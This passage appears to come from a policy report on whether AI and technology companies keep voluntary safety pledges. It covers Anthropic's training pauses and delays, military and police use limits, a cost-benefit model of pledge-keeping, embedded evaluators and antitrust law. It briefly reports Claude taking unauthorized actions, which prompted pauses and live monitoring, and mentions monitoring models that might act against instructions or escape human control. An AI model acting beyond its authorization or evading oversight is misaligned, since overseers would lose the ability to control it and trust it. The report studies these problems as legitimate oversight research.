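Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that it disclosed its summer pauses on 31 August or 1 September, after OpenAI had announced its own. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by then. It used the pauses to add live monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which it trains and tests models. Teams reassigned during the pauses had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs, which is a stricter test than waiting for a date.

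In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer. The next three measures came with a second essay on 30 November. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused Anthropic to delay training its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment.

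This delay closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February 2026. The company decided its security and alignment were not good enough for the next model, so it delayed training. But Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay at the time. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot judge whether that progress is sufficient.

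An earlier promise may have influenced the pause in releases that Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic still promised to keep its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as before, and its policy would have barred the release of a new model with weaker filters. Anthropic did not say that such a promise required the pause, and it kept selling its existing models.

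Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, it would commit Anthropic to ambitious security projects and to outside review of any heavily redacted report, but it would not require a delay unless one of the competitor situations also applied.

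Investors did not punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the November essay, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. A single morning's price is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news and the shares had been unusually low the week before, but the rise still counts against the idea that any pause must alarm the market.

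### How much time did the measures buy?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it could keep improving its methods while the large training run waited. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

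The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model and temporarily removes the tool that would speed up the next round of research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic applied the wait throughout the period in which AI comes to automate AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

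These figures depend on the assumption that AI will soon drive most AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. If computing power remains the main constraint, the 14-day wait might have a smaller effect and the training delay a larger one.

Amodei also wanted the training delay mainly as time to improve security and alignment, rather than as a way to postpone danger. Six weeks of work by an extra 100 specialists could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. The estimate is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic slowed AI down by six weeks, but it does not measure how much safer the next model will be.

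In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström considers the 14-day wait plainly inadequate and thinks developers should stop altogether. Häggström assumes for argument's sake that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

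The 14-day wait is a new limit, and outsiders can easily remember its length. But its wording leaves Anthropic some freedom. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking a promise. The wait begins "after training", but a developer could put an unfinished version of a model to work before then. It also covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which ones do.

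### What a pause promised in advance is worth

Incidents prompted three of these six measures, and Anthropic's judgements about its own readiness and the need for slower progress prompted the other three. None followed from a test result that crossed a threshold the company had set years earlier. A developer's recent security failures would therefore be more useful for predicting the next pause than its old safety framework.

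Rivals' behaviour may have helped too. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of each other in the summer, and both backed calls to pace the industry. Each had less to lose by pausing while the other did. This fits Anthropic's argument that restraint is easier when it is shared. But Anthropic later found a unilateral delay worthwhile, which weakens Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody.

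The pauses that companies chose were short or let them continue much of their work. Anthropic's original promise, which it withdrew, was to pause until safeguards were adequate, however long that took. A developer can choose a six-week delay because it knows roughly what it will lose, but it cannot know this for an open-ended pause.

Advance pledges can still be useful. ASL-3 came with safeguards that Anthropic could describe in detail and afford to build, and the company built them before releasing the model that might have needed them. A similar promise about the next, well-understood step deserves more confidence than the starting rate of about 35% for limits, although one case can't justify a precise figure. A promise to stop even if competitors don't, for as long as it takes, at a level of capability that is still years away deserves much less than 35%. The company behind the only prominent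 example withdrew it after 29 months, as the threshold approached.

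## Checking the record on military and police use

A ban on certain customers or uses is tested sooner than a promise to pause, because the ban usually applies from the day a company announces it, while the promise applies only once a model becomes dangerous enough. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened or removed a ban on military uses. Anthropic relaxed most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, and lost most of its classified Pentagon work as a result.

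### OpenAI, Google and Meta change their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", The Intercept (2024) reported. The new policy dropped the military ban but kept a rule against harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, but would not comment on whether the rule against harm excluded military use in general. OpenAI gave a more specific reason to the business technology site Verdict, saying that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this.

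That was a good reason to make an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract that covered warfighting as well as office work, according to the Future of Life Institute. The military ban is coded as "dropped". The weapons rule stayed in place, but it is hard to reconcile with defences that shoot down drones unless it covers only weapons aimed at people.

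Google adopted a narrower ban in response to staff protests. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and at least a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which was worth less than $10 million. It then published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue other military work.

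Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months, so this ban also counts as "dropped". Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Russia had invaded Ukraine since 2018, but Google had not made its promise conditional on peace. In April 2026, about 600 employees wrote to oppose deeper Pentagon partnerships. Within days, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model on classified networks.

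Meta narrowed its ban on military use of its Llama models, which anyone can download. The ban had been in place since at least July 2023. In November 2024 Meta exempted American agencies, their contractors and four close allies, and in September 2025 it added more allied countries, NATO and EU institutions. Meta presented the change as a patriotic duty. The original ban had also been hard to enforce. Three days before the first exemption, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta said this adaptation broke its rules.

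### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic began selling to defence and intelligence agencies in 2024 and never refused military work altogether after that. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some offensive hacking. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

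In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic offered to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

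Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities.

Anthropic feared that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's order. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it affected only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so most customers would be unaffected. Even so, by September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to the department's technology chief, cited in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

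### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic also showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin found the government's fears hard to reconcile with an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

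The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

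The rulings concern different laws, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law even though Lin blocked the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

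Anthropic's two limits are coded "kept" whatever the courts decide, and they are the clearest case of an AI company holding to a limit despite known, heavy consequences. But the code covers only what Anthropic agreed to permit. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so outsiders cannot judge whether the military always obeyed them. The limits also may not have been absolute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the military called to ask. And Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, so it could later lift that limit without contradicting itself.

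The added effect on the military is harder to see than the effect on Anthropic. Within a day of Trump's ban, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. After public criticism, it added a clause against "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" makes a breach hard to prove because the military could describe surveillance as accidental. Outsiders also can't inspect classified use, so this limit "cannot be judged". Still, OpenAI might not have added the clause without the publicity from Anthropic's dispute.

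### Military work inside the limits

Critics argue that the dispute made Anthropic look more opposed to military AI than it is. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military works closely with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, based on contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including its reported link to an air strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

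The strike killed well over 100 people, most of them children. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude may have been involved in the targeting through Maven, a Pentagon system that Anthropic's partner Palantir helps provide. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June, the military was still investigating and the cause of the strike was still disputed.

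Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. His claim fits the wording of Anthropic's limit, which prohibited weapons that act without a person and so did not cover a system that suggests targets for an officer to approve. But an officer who approves many suggestions quickly may add little judgement, and the limit did not specify how much checking the officer must do. Amodei also had to trust that a human had decided, since the company could not see what happened.

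### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days of one another. Studies had found that some of these systems misidentified dark-skinned people more often.

Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until Congress passed a national law governing it. Congress has not passed one, and in 2024 Microsoft repeated the ban in the terms for its Azure OpenAI service. On the public evidence, the pledge counts as "kept". Microsoft gave up little by making it, since the company said in 2020 that it had no such customers. The pledge did not mention federal agencies.

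In 2020 Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause covered only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, and that the service has many other features, such as detecting weapons. The 2020 announcement referred more broadly to "facial recognition technology", but that doesn't include detecting weapons either. This pledge also counts as "kept", unless evidence emerges that the FBI compared faces.

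IBM went further and told Congress it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition to anyone. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a British government contract, worth about $70 million, for a biometric system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its pledge because the system compared photographs with a database and could not scan crowds on video. A reader in 2020 would probably not have expected IBM to build face matching for the police, but IBM never defined "general purpose", so the case "cannot be judged".

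The three companies mostly kept their word, but this probably did little to reduce police use of facial recognition, because police forces could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI.

### Robots without guns

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". Ghost Robotics, whose robot dogs had already appeared with a rifle attached, did not sign.

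No public evidence shows that Boston Dynamics or the other four Western companies have armed a robot, so their pledge counts as "kept". Unitree's pledge "cannot be judged", because nobody outside the company knows how carefully it reviewed its customers, or how much review was "possible". American marines tested a rocket launcher on one of its robot dogs in 2023, and an American company sold another with a flamethrower mounted on it. In a 2024 exercise in Cambodia, Chinese soldiers used rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. Its robots are cheap and widely available, so buyers could have armed them without its help.

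### Did narrow limits last longer?

| Limit | Breadth | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | Broad | Dropped |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | Broad | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: its wider restrictions on military use | Broad | Narrowed |
| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | Broad | Cannot be judged |
| Google: no weapons or unlawful surveillance | Narrow | Dropped |
| Anthropic: no autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Narrow | Kept |
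| Amazon: no face comparison for police investigations | Narrow | Kept |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police departments | Narrow | Kept |
| Robot makers: no armed general-purpose robots | Narrow | Kept, except that Unitree cannot be judged |

Leaving IBM out, companies kept four of the five narrow limits and none of the three broad ones. This difference could easily be luck. If breadth made no difference, the four kept limits would all be narrow about 7% of the time (5 ÷ 70). If IBM's limit counts as kept, a result at least this favourable to narrow limits would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because labelling the limits "broad" or "narrow" was a judgement made after the outcomes were known.

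Selection also explains some of the pattern. Anthropic's two limits were bound to outlast its wider restrictions because they are what remained after the company had relaxed or offered to give up the rest. Another possible explanation is that companies keep limits that cost them little revenue. Microsoft gave up no existing police customers, and Boston Dynamics had no business in armed robots to lose. Google's ban was also narrow, but it kept the company out of a growing market, and Google dropped it.

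Narrow limits could still plausibly last. A broad ban covers harmless work as well as dangerous work, as OpenAI's did with cybersecurity, and each reasonable exception makes the rest easier to abandon. Anthropic could defend two specific prohibitions while continuing to sell the Pentagon almost everything else. But for someone who wants to keep AI out of war, those two prohibitions are a much smaller promise than the ban OpenAI deleted.

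## Adjusting for verifiability, cost and competition

A starting rate gives the same odds to every pledge of the same kind, including Google's ban on weapons work, which Google deleted, and Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, which Anthropic kept at great expense. A better estimate also accounts for what the company stands to gain or lose once the pledge constrains it.

### A condition for keeping a pledge

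A company that is able to keep a pledge has a financial reason to do so when:

cost of keeping it < (chance of detection × loss if caught) + direct benefit of keeping it

- The cost is what the company gives up by keeping the pledge instead of breaking it. It should be measured when the pledge binds, because on the day of the announcement it is often close to zero.
- The chance of detection is the probability that outsiders discover a breach and can show that it was one. Vague wording lowers it as effectively as secrecy.
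- The loss if caught includes departing customers and staff, a lower share price, new regulation and any legal penalty. It can be tiny. The media covered only three of the 88 missed emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues studied.
- The direct benefit is whatever the company gains from keeping the pledge even if nobody is watching, such as fewer accidents.

Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before it releases a model. The tests need three more months, and waiting would cost $300 million in sales. If the developer skips them, there is a 30% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $500 million. The tests would also save it $50 million in later repairs. Keeping the promise therefore has an expected benefit of $200 million (0.3 × 500 + 50), which is less than the $300 million in lost sales, so the developer has a financial reason to break its promise.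 It would have a financial reason to keep the promise only if the chance of detection were above 50% ((300 − 50) ÷ 500).

Now a rival announces a similar model for next month. Some customers will switch if the developer waits, so waiting costs $200 million more. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 90%. If the rival's progress pushed the cost above $550 million, even certain detection would not be enough, although the pledge and the people who made it had not changed.

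The developer could also revise the pledge openly, at a cost of, say, $100 million in lost trust. Keeping the pledge costs a net $250 million and secretly breaking it an expected $150 million, so revision is the cheapest choice. If better monitoring doubled the chance of detection to 60%, the expected cost of secretly breaking the pledge would rise to $300 million, but revision would still cost $100 million. Better monitoring alone can therefore lead a developer to revise its pledge openly instead of breaking it secretly, without changing when it releases the model.

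Gallagher cites a similar prediction from July 2024, when Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund large training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

A company can also avoid acting on an if-then commitment by finding that the condition hasn't been met, because it usually measures the condition itself. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders would have struggled to tell if it had.

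Anyone applying the condition needs to estimate the direct benefit before the outcome is known. Otherwise, they can explain any costly promise that a company kept by supposing that it placed a high value on its principles. The condition also covers only a company's willingness to keep a promise. Tesla had strong reasons to deliver a self-driving car on time but was unable to.

### The race between two companies

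Two companies must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model until its safeguards are ready. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and its rival faces the same choices.

| What happens | Payoff | Payoff if racing also costs 1.5 in accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The company races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| The company holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
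| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |

The middle column shows a prisoner's dilemma, like Farrell and Rabin's joint project. The company does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), so its promise to hold back if the rival does is not credible.

When accidents are taken into account, as in the right-hand column, the company does better to hold back if its rival does (3 against 2.5) and to race if its rival races (0.5 against 0). The same conditional promise is now believable, provided that each company trusts the other enough. If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q from holding back and 2q + 0.5 from racing, so holding back is better when q is above 50%. With three rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement, the company would need to be about 79% sure of each (0.79³ ≈ 0.5), assuming their decisions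 are independent.

Senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer fit the right-hand column, since both companies had just seen from security incidents how haste could hurt them. But Anthropic's later decision to delay training on its own fits neither column unless it expected its rivals to slow down too, or thought that a six-week delay would do it little harm.

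### Ten pledges compared

The table rates ten pledges from the record on five possible predictors. Outside data is "good" if outsiders could see the result themselves or received regular figures. Control is the extent to which the company could produce the promised result by deciding to.

| Pledge | Outside data | Cost when binding | Rivalry | Control | Revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
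| Carmakers: automatic braking | Good | Low | Low | High | Hard | Kept |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police | Medium | Low | Low | High | Easy | Kept |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Medium | Medium | High | High | Easy | Kept, after revisions |
| xAI: honesty threshold | Medium | Medium | High | High | Easy | Broken, later dropped |
| Amazon: halve injury rate | Good | Medium | Medium | Medium | Easy | Broken |
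| Tesla: drive across the US by the end of 2017 | Good | High | Medium | Low | Easy | Broken |
| Google: no weapons work | Medium | High | High | High | Easy | Dropped |
| Anthropic: two military limits | Medium | High | High | High | Easy | Kept |
| Anthropic: pause at higher safety levels | Poor | High | High | High | Easy | Revised before it applied |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | Poor | High | High | High | Easy | Cannot be judged |

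Cost predicts these outcomes best. Companies kept both low-cost pledges, one of the three medium-cost pledges, and one of the four high-cost pledges with a known outcome. Rivalry looks important too, but the two pledges with little rivalry were also the two low-cost ones, so it is impossible to separate the two predictors using these cases. Control matters mostly when a company lacks it, as in Tesla's case. The effect of ease of revision can't be tested because only the braking pledge was hard to revise.

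The availability of outside data was a surprisingly poor predictor of whether companies kept their pledges. They kept one of the three pledges with good data and three of the five with medium data. Anyone could see that no Tesla had driven itself across the country, and unions could calculate Amazon's injury rate from its government filings, but neither company suffered much for missing its target. Outside data should therefore raise the estimated chance that a company will keep a pledge only if being seen to miss it would hurt the company. The carmakers had more to fear, because IIHS published each carmaker's progress while safety groups were asking for a binding rule.

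Two pairs of cases are evidence against using a simple formula. xAI's honesty threshold and Anthropic's ASL-3 rule have the same ratings but opposite outcomes. One possible reason is that Anthropic's safeguards let it sell a stronger model, while xAI would have had to hold back or retrain a coding model whose customers probably didn't care about its honesty score. Google's weapons ban and Anthropic's military limits also have the same ratings, but Anthropic kept its limits even when it expected to lose billions of dollars. High cost is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a company will keep a commitment, but not to zero.

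The ratings are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and there are only ten cases. Even if cost made no difference, both low-cost pledges would be among the four that were kept about one time in six (4/9 × 3/8).

The way pledges enter the sample may also bias it. Companies tend to make and complete the easy ones first, as happened with cage-free eggs. Researchers more often score pledges they can verify, so pledges like OpenAI's on computing power drop out of the count. If companies break hidden promises more often than visible ones, the public record makes them look more reliable than they are. Journalists who look for failures bias the record in the opposite direction.

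Companies may also accept verifiable wording because they already expect to succeed, in which case the wording does not cause them to keep their commitments. The carmakers could accept a 95% target and annual publication partly because they already knew how to fit the brakes. Forcing the same terms on a company that does not expect to succeed would expose its failure but not prevent it.

### Archives and whistleblowers

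An archive of company policies is the cheapest way to make pledges easier to check. The Midas Project runs one called Watchtower, which also lists possible violations. With such an archive, a company that deletes a paragraph from a policy can no longer assume the old version is lost.

The archive helps less when people disagree about what a commitment means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions. Near the start of its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that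 could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

An archive also doesn't show what happens inside a company, which often becomes public only when employees talk. *Fortune*'s account of OpenAI's computing pledge relied on about six people who knew the team. Such people may risk their jobs or shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between giving up vested equity and signing an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from those terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for protection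 against retaliation and an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and outside experts.

A protected channel for employees to report broken pledges makes detection more likely, even when a pledge produces no public data. But one employee may have seen only part of what happened, or may have a grievance, so documents are usually better evidence than recollections.

### Assessors inside the companies

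Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says their tasks include verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. They can follow a model through training, whereas other outside testers have often received only the finished version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

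Amodei called for "employee-like access" for assessors on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to veto their findings. Anthropic had kept that right over an earlier METR review of its August risk report but did not use it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

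OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable; employees' remarks that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
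| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also let it ask for time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the delay could also mean that a finding comes out after the release of the model it concerns.

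All three assessors can at least tell readers when the restrictions affected their conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which access requests OpenAI declined. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI and will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

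METR's work at Anthropic has already shown what access can add. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Such small differences matter because one of the tests in Anthropic's policy is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

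Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The earlier, lighter review had no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, also reported almost no further redactions that mattered to its conclusions. It seems that assessors with deeper access learn more but can show less of their evidence, at least while rivals can also read the reports.

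Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which makes it a poor channel for whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

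In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's own pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by widening access, and it and Transluce have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027.

Even ideal assessors would change only part of the condition for keeping a pledge, because they raise the chance of detection while the loss if caught may stay small. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argues that assessors "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as a requirement to fix what they find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough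 to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Assessors are therefore likely to be most useful for checking specific actions, such as whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research.

### Joint limits and antitrust law

A joint limit can reduce the cost that rivalry adds. In the earlier example, if the rival also waited, the developer's cost would fall from $500 million to $300 million, and the required chance of detection would fall from 90% to 50%. The braking pledge had this advantage. A conditional limit, under which each company holds back only while the others do, works similarly, but each company must know what the others are doing.

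Elon Musk has proposed that developers test one another's models before release, which would provide some of that knowledge but also expose trade secrets. An independent assessor could confirm that a company is keeping a limit without telling competitors how its models work. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company has announced that METR will monitor a shared limit. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a standards body to test models before release.

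American antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each publicly agreed. They claim that subscribers will get less for their money, and want to represent paying customers nationwide. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, only to companies using "collective restraint" as a substitute.

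The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely reach similar views in public. That may be difficult, since public support for an essay sets no common date or limit. A detailed joint pause would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers must not compete on price because doing so would make buildings less safe.

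Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right. Companies can share test methods or security advice at fairly low legal risk, but an agreement on when to train or release models carries more risk because it directly limits what customers can buy.

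Supporters of an antitrust exemption can argue that without one, lawyers will stop companies from discussing the limits that would make restraint commercially viable. Opponents can answer that the largest developers might use the exemption to protect their position or to delay products for commercial reasons. The Justice Department can already review a proposed arrangement and state in a letter whether it intends to challenge it, but the letter does not prevent private lawsuits.

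If the government imposed a limit on every developer, they would not need to agree on one among themselves. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for such a limit, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

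## Adjusting for law: when a voluntary pledge can be enforced

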